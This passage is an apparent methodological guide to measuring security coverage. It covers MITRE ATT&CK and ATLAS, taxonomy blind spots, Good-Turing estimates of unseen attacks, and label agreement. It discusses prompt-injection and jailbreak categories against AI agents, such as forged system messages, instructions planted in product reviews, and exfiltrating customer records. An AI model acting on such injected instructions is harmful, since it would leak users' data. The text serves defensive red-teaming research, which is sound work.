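A cell can also be green when the defender's rules miss most ways of carrying out the technique. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026), whose author leads detection engineering at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, gives the example of scheduled tasks. An intruder on a Windows computer can create one with the command-line program schtasks.exe, with PowerShell, or by editing the Registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. A rule that looks only for schtasks.exe turns the technique green, but an intruder can create the same task by editing the Registry without triggering the rule.

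Feffer calls each distinct way of carrying out a technique an implementation, and proposes counting those as well. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, its implementation coverage is 2/8.

Suppose the pharmacy's security team is worried about ten techniques, each with eight implementations. The team has one rule for each of six techniques, and each rule detects two implementations.

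Technique coverage = 6 / 10 = 60%

Implementation coverage = (6 × 2) / (10 × 8) = 12 / 80 = 15%

Neither figure is the chance of catching an intruder. If most intruders use the two implementations that the rules detect, the pharmacy will catch far more than 15% of the attacks on these techniques. That could change quickly if intruders learned what the rules detect. Even with a rule for every implementation, the pharmacy could still miss attacks, because some rules are easy to evade. A rule that matches a particular filename fails when the intruder renames the file. Feffer's method therefore also scores how hard a rule is to evade and how well it separates attacks from normal activity.

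*Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, examines 144 Sigma rules for Windows security logs and concludes that their ATT&CK labels alone don't show the depth or quality of detection. Markovic (2026) reports in *Threat detection dashboards are masking security coverage gaps* that 47% of the 14,652 detections in another analysis needed fixing.

A list of implementations can have blind spots, just as a list of techniques can. MITRE compiled its list from examples in ATT&CK and from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small tests. If only one group of attackers knew a ninth way to create a scheduled task, it would be missing from the denominator. Even so, a company learns much more from a score of 2/8 than from a green square.

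### What 100% means in the ATT&CK Evaluations

MITRE also tests security products. In each round of its ATT&CK Evaluations, which began in 2018, MITRE staff choose one or two known attacker groups and imitate their methods on a test network where vendors have installed their products. The vendors know in advance which groups MITRE will imitate and can study those groups' past attacks.

*Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzes the first four rounds. MITRE rates how much a product noticed about each step of the attack. At the lowest level, called telemetry, the product records the event but doesn't recognize it as malicious, so it raises no alarm. At the highest level, it identifies what the attacker is doing and why.

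MITRE names no winners, so vendors can choose how to summarize their results. After the round that imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7, the security company CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection across all 20 steps. Shen and colleagues point out that the 20 steps consisted of 174 substeps. The last two percentages in this table are calculated from their figures.

| What counts as a detection | Result | Share |
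|---|---|---|
| Detection of a step, as CrowdStrike counted it | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Any record of a substep | 152 of 174 | 87% |
| An alarm for a substep | 64 of 174 | 37% |

The 37% may not be the fairest score. An alarm at every substep could overwhelm an analyst, and one clear alarm early in the attack might be enough to stop it. A simple percentage also gives every step equal weight, though some matter more than others. In a scenario from 2022, a Windows program loaded a malicious file that the attackers had downloaded. A product that missed this step would have had trouble connecting the attackers' preparations with everything they did next, while missing another loaded file in the same scenario made little difference.

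Even a perfect result covers only a small part of ATT&CK. The 2022 round used 46 techniques, about a quarter of the 191 that Virkud and colleagues counted. It also tested only one way of carrying out each attack, which is the same weakness a static AI benchmark has. MITRE marked detections that vendors got by changing their products' settings during the test, but the headline percentage doesn't show those marks. Results are also hard to compare across years because MITRE has changed its categories and counting rules between rounds.

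MITRE has since broadened the tests. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* describes a round that added cloud services, as well as devices that don't run the vendors' software, such as a contractor's laptop. Many vendors had a blind spot for those devices. This resembles the AI experiments where moving an injection from a tool's output to its description changed which models looked safest. *MITRE Doesn't Pick Winners* (TechSpective, 2025) welcomed the more realistic attacks in that year's round but said the process had at times encouraged "teaching to the test".

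Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* recommends using the results to find where each product is weakest and what other protection a company needs. AI buyers could read benchmark results the same way, but they would need results for each category, not only the average.

### A million sightings and the missing planes

A defender might try to improve the score by giving more weight to techniques attackers use often. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense collected data for this in its Sightings project, which analyzed more than a million security events over 26 months. Security companies and other organizations supplied the events and labeled them with ATT&CK techniques.

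The project's researchers warn that the data describe only the attacks that people found. If attackers use a technique 1,000 times in each of two years, and defenders improve their detection rate from 10% to 30%, sightings will rise from 100 to 300 even though attackers haven't changed their behavior. A technique that nobody can detect will have no sightings, even if attackers use it often.

The labels add more uncertainty. Software generated most of the events and nobody checked them by hand, so an unknown number are false alarms. Two analysts might also correctly label the same attack differently, one as use of PowerShell and the other as use of a stolen account. Updates to ATT&CK can also change the rankings. Timestomp, in which an intruder alters a file's dates to hide changes, was among the 15 most common techniques in the data until MITRE merged it into a broader technique.

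*Survivorship Bias and Red Teaming*, a 2021 post on the security blog Embrace the Red, compares records of known attacks to a story about the statistician Abraham Wald. During the Second World War, the US military wanted to reinforce planes where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. Wald recommended reinforcing the areas without holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Similarly, a matrix of known attacks draws attention to techniques that someone survived, noticed and described.

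The post slightly overstates the problem when it says that the matrix contains only behavior already seen in the wild, since Strom and colleagues also allow some techniques from research that have no known use. But the problem is worse than Wald's in one respect, because the military knew how many planes were missing, whereas nobody knows how many intrusions have gone unnoticed. The post recommends that experienced red teams spend much of their time on techniques that the defenders haven't highlighted and on threats outside ATT&CK. Other staff can check whether the existing detections work.

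### ATLAS and the lessons for AI

ATLAS, MITRE's AI counterpart to ATT&CK, has the same basic structure. In May 2026, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense announced that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, had helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS also moved to monthly releases. A red team that reports its ATLAS coverage should state which release it used, because its percentage could fall within weeks as new techniques are added.

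AI red teams can adopt the idea behind implementation coverage by reporting how many distinct attacks they tried in each category. Marking role-play as "covered" could mean that a team tried one saved prompt or fifty different scenarios. But a list of implementations will be much less complete for language than for Windows, because an attacker can reword an injection almost endlessly. Windows has a limited number of ways to create a scheduled task, and defenders can look for system activity that an intruder would find hard to avoid.

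The method works better for the actions an AI agent takes. Someone who wants the pharmacy's assistant to email customer records to a stranger can word the attack in many ways, but the assistant still has to send the records somewhere. Testers could list the tools and other routes by which data can leave the system, and report how many of them they tried.

AI testers also need to decide which attacks to include in the denominator. The endpoint products had no rules for some techniques because the activity happened where the products couldn't monitor it. AI red teams have a similar problem, since they usually can't run attacks on the internals of commercial models. Counting those attacks as untested makes a team's coverage look low for a reason it can't fix, but silently dropping them makes coverage look better than it should. The team could instead report coverage of the attacks it was able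 to try and list the others separately.

Security teams can use incident counts to set priorities for ordinary networks, as long as they allow for what the counts miss. AI red teams have much less data. Virkud and colleagues took lists of 718 pieces of software and 135 attackers from ATT&CK, while the main analysis of named prompt injection incidents covered thirteen. With so few cases, testers have little reason to skip an AI technique just because it hasn't appeared in an incident.

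ATT&CK won't fill this gap soon. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), its October 2026 release added AI-related techniques and a campaign in which attackers used AI to help break into Mexican government systems. Such a case is evidence about criminals who use AI as a tool, but much weaker evidence about how someone would attack the pharmacy's assistant.

ATLAS partly compensates for its thin record by labeling each technique's maturity, which separates techniques attackers have used in real incidents from those only demonstrated. The label lets ATLAS include new research without presenting it as common criminal practice. Users can also filter the matrix by maturity, and a company with little time might reasonably test the techniques from real incidents first.

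It would be a mistake to hide the techniques that only researchers have demonstrated and treat the remaining list as complete, because that would bring back the survivorship problem. Whether anyone has reported criminals using a technique may be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Researchers demonstrated EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, before anyone reported a criminal using it, but it worked against a product that companies already relied on.

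## How to check a taxonomy for blind spots

Teams that rely on a list of attacks can check it for blind spots, whoever wrote it. Some checks can reveal a missing category, but others show only that a category is vague or that a coverage figure is too high, so a team usually needs more than one check.

### Counting attacks that fit nowhere

The simplest check is to collect attacks from a source that had no part in making the taxonomy, assign each one to a category, and count those that fit none. Two of the five attacks on the online pharmacy fit none of its engineers' three categories. The engineers can also use these misfits to see roughly which categories to add.

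Iyer and colleagues report a much lower rate for their list of 507 attack types. They extracted 2,521 distinct attacks from research papers, and 161 of them (6.4%) matched no type. They reviewed these by hand and dropped them all. Papers had presented 41 of the 161 as new. About 15 of those were umbrella terms such as "semantic manipulation", about 18 were out of scope or not attacks at all, and about 8 were borderline. The researchers concluded that no type was missing. They may be right, but they built the list and also decided whether each misfit was a gap in it. Most of the list also came from the same papers, so the check wasn't independent.

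Broad categories can hide attacks that fit the taxonomy poorly. Sixty of the 507 types are catch-alls that each hold ten or more attacks, and the largest, for altered images, holds 126. The six catch-alls for which Iyer and colleagues give totals hold 361 attacks. The other 54 must hold at least 540, so catch-alls contain at least 901 of the 2,360 matched attacks, or 38%.

Many of these attacks are probably minor variants of one method, so a crowded category doesn't always hide a gap. But the researchers suggest splitting the altered-image type into four, including visible patches and text drawn into the picture. A red team that tried one patch and marked the whole type as tested would never have tested drawn text.

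The matching procedure was also biased toward finding a match. An AI model did 95% of the matching. It was told to return the closest type unless the text wasn't an attack or no type captured how the attack worked, and with about 500 types, one is usually close. Experts checked 200 of the matches and found 16 errors, including two texts that weren't attacks.

PIAtlas's classes hide injections that don't fit the taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis have annotators test for the other five classes first and label any injection that passes none of those tests as instruction manipulation. An injection that worked in some unknown way would therefore look like a plain command. A team could search for such cases among "plain commands" that succeed against a system that resists other plain commands.

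An explicit "Other" label makes it easier to see which attacks don't fit a taxonomy. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) sorts an attacker model's successful attacks into seven families by comparing each attack with a short description of each family. An attack goes under "Other" if its similarity to the nearest description is below 0.25. Readers can then see whether the share of attacks under "Other" grows as the attacker learns. That share also depends on the threshold, because a higher one would put more of the same attacks under "Other".

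#### When every list draws on the same papers

If new attacks come from the same publications as the list, a good fit is only weak evidence that the list is complete. Iyer and colleagues compared their collection of papers with the references of an independent survey. Their collection lacked 18 of the survey's 26 attack papers within their scope, but their list already included every technique in those 18 papers because papers in the collection had cited them.

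The researchers reasonably conclude that the missing papers left no gaps, but the result also shows how much the two sources overlap. An attack known only to criminals or to one company's red team would appear in neither source.

A program that extracts attacks from papers can also miss obscure ones before anyone tries to match them to the taxonomy. An expert read 13 papers and found 85 attacks described in enough detail to understand. The program had missed nine of them, all lesser-known, even when a paper described them as fully as the famous ones it caught. A misfit count is most useful for unusual attacks, so missing them makes the taxonomy look more complete than it is.

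A harder test would use attacks that the taxonomy's builders couldn't have read about. They could freeze a dated version, collect attacks from incidents, contests and private red teaming over the next six months, and ask outsiders to count those that don't fit. Microsoft did an informal version of this when it revised its agent taxonomy after a year of field work.

### When one taxonomy writes and scores the attacks

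AutoPI covered more PIAtlas techniques than its rivals, but it generates its injections from PIAtlas, so the result could be circular. Damianakis and Psounis took three precautions against this.

Claude Opus 5.5 labeled every attacker's successful injections without knowing who wrote them or which technique they were supposed to use. It read each text three times, and a technique counted if at least two readings found it. Of 132 successes from AutoPI's sweep, 97 (73%) showed the intended sub-technique, so labeling by intended sub-technique would have mislabeled the other 35.

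They also compared equal numbers of successes, because an attacker with 800 successes has more chances to show a rare technique than one with 100. They then used a measure of variety that doesn't depend on PIAtlas. They replaced each attacker's goal with a placeholder, had a text encoder convert the remaining text into a list of numbers, and calculated the average distance between pairs of injections, where identical texts have a distance of 0.

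| Measure | AutoPI, full sweep | PIMiner | Climbing the Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques in 98 successes, AgentDojo | 22.9 | 20.4 | 16.5 |
| Techniques in 132 successes, harder AgentDojo scenarios | 26.0 | 20.8 | 17.1 |
| Techniques in 8 successes, IPI Arena | 8.8 | 16.9 | 13.5 |
| Average distance, AgentDojo | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Average distance, IPI Arena | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

The harder scenarios are those that AgentDojo's fixed attack doesn't break. AutoPI's lead in number of techniques held on AgentDojo but not on IPI Arena. Even on AgentDojo, its lead over PIMiner was much smaller than the raw totals of 31 and 22 suggest. On IPI Arena, a PIMiner injection combined 5.2 techniques on average and an AutoPI injection only 1.6, so a handful of PIMiner's attacks show more techniques than the same number of AutoPI's. The same happens on AgentDojo in samples of eight, and AutoPI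 leads there only in samples of 60 or more successful attacks.

The distances depend on the encoder. With a second encoder, PIMiner had the most varied attacks on AgentDojo and Climbing the Hill had the most varied on IPI Arena. AutoPI had the most varied attacks on the harder AgentDojo scenarios with both encoders, which is the best evidence that its variety isn't just a product of its own categories.

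Length may also affect the distances. The sweep's successful injections had a median of 31 words on AgentDojo, compared with 219 for Climbing the Hill. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* controls for this by comparing only pairs of similar length.

The model provider's safety filter also interfered with the labeling. It blocked 5.2% of the labeling calls, and Damianakis and Psounis excluded any text left with fewer than two readings. On AgentDojo, this removed 10% of the scenarios PIMiner had broken and 5% of those Climbing the Hill had broken, but at most three scenarios from any AutoPI run. If the excluded texts used unusual techniques, the measured coverage of PIMiner and Climbing the Hill is too low.

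None of these checks can show that PIAtlas is complete, because a labeler who has only PIAtlas categories can't report a new one. A more direct test would be to write attacks from one taxonomy and score them with another, such as HackAPrompt's 29 techniques. Damianakis and Psounis leave trials with other taxonomies to future work. A team could also read pairs of attacks with the same labels that are far apart according to the encoder. Many would differ only in writing style, but some might show that one category contains two kinds of attack.

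### Estimating the chance of something new

Statisticians can estimate how likely the next observation is to be of a kind not yet seen. The best-known method is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) defines it as the fraction of samples that occur exactly once. For attacks, this becomes

chance that the next attack uses an unseen technique ≈ techniques seen exactly once / attacks sampled

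If a red team samples 500 attacks on the pharmacy's assistant and 10 techniques appear exactly once, the estimated chance that the next attack uses a technique not in the sample is 10 / 500 = 2%. This is because if the team set aside one of the 500 attacks at random, its technique would be missing from the other 499 only if that technique appeared once in the full sample, which is true of 10 attacks.

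The 2% is the chance that the next attack uses a new technique, not the share of techniques that are missing. It could reflect one missing technique that makes up 2% of attacks, or 200 missing techniques that make up 0.01% each.

The estimate is also uncertain. The guarantee in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes an error term of √(ln(4/γ)/N), where N is the sample size and γ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 500 attacks and γ = 0.05, this is √(ln 80 / 500) ≈ 0.094, so the guarantee allows the true chance to be more than 11%. Typical errors are much smaller, but the team can't rule out a large one without assuming something about how common each technique is.

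#### Species, software bugs and attacks

Ecologists use the same method to estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied it to fuzzers, programs that search for bugs by feeding software large numbers of generated inputs. Each input corresponds to an animal, and each behavior it triggers, such as a path through the code, corresponds to a species. If a fuzzer runs for a week and finds no vulnerability, the method estimates how likely the next input is to trigger one.

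The mathematics assumes that each draw is independent of earlier ones. Many fuzzers deliberately violate this assumption by producing more inputs like those that worked. Böhme tested the method on one of these, AFL, which ran on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The method's error shrank as AFL generated more inputs.

Even an accurate estimate covers only what the fuzzer can reach. Similarly, a red team that attacks the pharmacy only through the chat box may get a very low estimate but learn nothing about instructions planted in product reviews.

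Adaptive attackers distort the estimate further. Suppose the pharmacy's red team finds a technique that works and sends 500 more attacks using it. The estimate falls from 2% (10 / 500) to 1% (10 / 1,000), although the team hasn't looked for anything new. Counting each person once per technique would help with contests, where many entries are repeats. It wouldn't help if the pharmacy later installed a new filter, because attackers might then turn to techniques they hadn't needed before.

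Labels can push the estimate in either direction:

- If labelers must choose from a fixed list, they will put an unlisted technique into an existing category. If five of the 500 attacks each used a different unlisted technique, the correct figure would be 15 / 500, or 3%, but the team would still report 2%.
- If people use several names for one technique, it may look like several rare ones. Iyer and colleagues found the GCG attack under 29 names in 376 papers.
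- If the categories are very broad, the estimate quickly reaches zero. After 500 attacks, a team would probably have seen each of the six PIAtlas classes more than once, even if a dozen sub-techniques had appeared only once.

#### The closest uses in AI

Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapt the idea to AI agents in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their method helps a developer decide when to stop testing, and it covers failures in ordinary use, not attacks. A developer who recalculates the Good-Turing estimate every day and stops once it looks low enough will tend to stop on a day when the estimate is too low by chance. Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks it.

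They tried this on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, after sorting the failures into 538 categories. To certify that a new kind of failure had less than a 10% chance of appearing in the next session, their method needed 3,045 sessions on average, each with a reliable label. A version that relied mostly on cheaper labels needed only 896 reliable ones, but 8,943 sessions. A small red team could seldom manage either, even for a target as lenient as 10%.

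Li and colleagues also let testers favor some tasks, provided the testers know how much more often they chose each task than users would. If testers chose refund requests ten times as often as customers make them, a new failure in one of those requests counts a tenth as much as it otherwise would. Red teams can rarely make this correction, because nobody knows how often real attackers would try each technique.

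One of their definitions could be useful to red teams because it lets a developer count a failure as new if no existing fix would deal with it. The attacks that had no place on the pharmacy engineers' list would then raise the estimate.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which concerns machine learning systems in general, extends the estimate from situations that never appeared in the data to those that appeared too few times. A red team could estimate how likely the next attack is to use a technique the team has tried fewer than, say, ten times. This would be stricter than counting a technique as covered after one attempt.

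A low estimate is more reassuring about accidents than about attacks. Even if customers stumble on an unknown failure in only 2% of conversations, an attacker who discovers the technique behind it can use it every time. Red teams can use the estimate to decide whether more sampling of the same kind is worthwhile, but they shouldn't report it as the risk of a successful attack.

### Measuring whether people agree on labels

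Every one of these checks depends on people or models assigning attacks to categories consistently. Researchers often measure consistency with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two experts labeled 115 attacks for Iyer and colleagues, choosing from 507 types. They chose the same type for 70.4% of the attacks, giving a kappa of 0.70. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. When the researchers compared the labels only by the 24 cells of their matrix, agreement rose to 86.1% and kappa to 0.84.

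Most of the disagreement was about how specific the label should be. In 29 of the 34 cases where the experts chose different types, one accepted the program's label and the other wanted a more specific type from the same branch. These differences would matter little to a red team that plans its work by branch, but a team that checks off individual types could easily get a different coverage figure depending on who did the labeling.

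The experts' disagreements about which cell an attack belonged in were concentrated in two of the smaller categories. They chose different cells for 6 of 15 attacks involving information disclosure and 4 of 15 involving service disruption. The samples are small, but labels seem least reliable for some of the attacks that benchmarks also neglect. The researchers settled the disagreements about information disclosure by applying their written rules, so clearer instructions might prevent some of them.

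For PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis could compare the AI's labels only with the first author's. The micro-F1 scores were 0.97 for classes and 0.92 for techniques. Micro-F1 combines the share of the AI's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that the AI found. Unlike kappa, it doesn't correct for chance agreement, so these scores can't be compared with a kappa of 0.70. Instruction manipulation applies to 99% of the texts, so a labeler could get that class nearly perfect by applying it to every text without reading any.

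A stronger test would be to give the written rules to at least two people who did not help build the taxonomy, let them answer "none of these", and report agreement for each category. The vendors' disagreements over ATT&CK labels are a good reason to use outsiders.

High agreement also can't show that a list is complete. Two of the pharmacy's engineers might both file a planted review under "refusal bypass" because it is the closest category on the list. They would agree perfectly even though the list has no category for planted reviews.

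### Changing how people write and report lists

Checks on a finished list work best if the people who wrote it have made gaps easy to notice. One inexpensive way to do this is to ask outsiders for attacks before showing them the list, since they would probably suggest variations on it if they saw it first. The pharmacy could describe its assistant to a few security researchers, a pharmacist and a seller, ask each to write down how they would abuse it, and compare their answers with the engineers' categories.

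Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark publish the share of its attacks that use each class, so that readers can see what it leaves out. In their AutoPI paper, Damianakis and Psounis also ask evaluators to report results for each class beside the overall attack success rate. The pharmacy's red team could combine the two in one table, with invented figures here:

| Kind of attack | Distinct attacks tried | Scenarios broken, out of 100 | Comment |
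|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded requests | 40 | 10 | |
| False claims of authority | 40 | 30 | |
| Forged system messages | 3 | 5 | Too few attacks to rely on |
| Requests spread over several messages | 0 | Not tested | The test sends single messages |
| Instructions planted in reviews | 0 | Not tested | The testers had no seller account |

An overall success rate would hide the last two rows. The table also keeps readers from mistaking 5 scenarios out of 100 for good resistance to forged messages.

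Measuring results for each class takes far more data than measuring an overall rate. Each attacker broke at most six scenarios on Claude Haiku 5.5, which is too few to divide among six classes. To measure how often each class works, testers would also have to keep attacking scenarios they had already broken, and AutoPI didn't do that in these tests.

Damianakis and Psounis also want benchmarks to include several distinct templates for every class, with extra ones for obfuscation, scenario framing and output coercion. In addition, they want a set of attacks written by people facing a live defense, which captures wordings that benchmark designers might not think of. But once testers save and replay that set, it becomes a static benchmark too, so they need to collect new attacks as systems change.

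Authors should date each revision and explain what changed, because even a small edit affects coverage. PIAtlas lists 131 sub-techniques, but the AutoPI paper uses 132 because it adds an entry for a technique that had none. Two teams could therefore find the same 78 sub-techniques and report slightly different percentages. Without rules for merging classes, a list also tends only to grow. Damianakis and Psounis set conditions for merging, such as evidence that models handle two of the parts they examine in a single decision.

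### Objections to longer and more public lists

A fuller public list might help attackers. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the benefit to defenders is much greater, since all their sources are already public and the list describes attacks too abstractly for anyone to reproduce them from it alone. This argument is persuasive for the individual techniques but less so for the analysis, because an attacker could use a chart of what no benchmark tests to guess where developers haven't looked.

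The risk is greater when a table shows the weakest category of a named product. A developer could give such results to customers and outside auditors immediately, and publish them after fixing the problem. MLCommons could keep its jailbreak attacks secret and still list the categories that have no test.

More categories can also mean less testing of each. Suppose a team can afford 1,320 attempts. Spread evenly over AutoPI's 132 sub-techniques, that is ten attempts each. If a sub-technique works 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

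1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

The team would miss the weakness more than half the time, yet could mark the category as tested. Combinations of techniques make the problem much worse. The median benchmark template that Damianakis and Psounis labeled uses three techniques, but AutoPI's sweep is designed to test one sub-technique at a time. The sub-techniques form 8,646 possible pairs and 374,660 sets of three, so 1,320 attempts would cover fewer than one in six pairs.

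A team with a limited budget could begin with a few attempts in every category, then concentrate on the categories where attacks showed any sign of working or could do the most harm. It should save some attempts for attacks outside the taxonomy and report how many it made in each category, so that a customer can distinguish ten failed attempts from a thousand.
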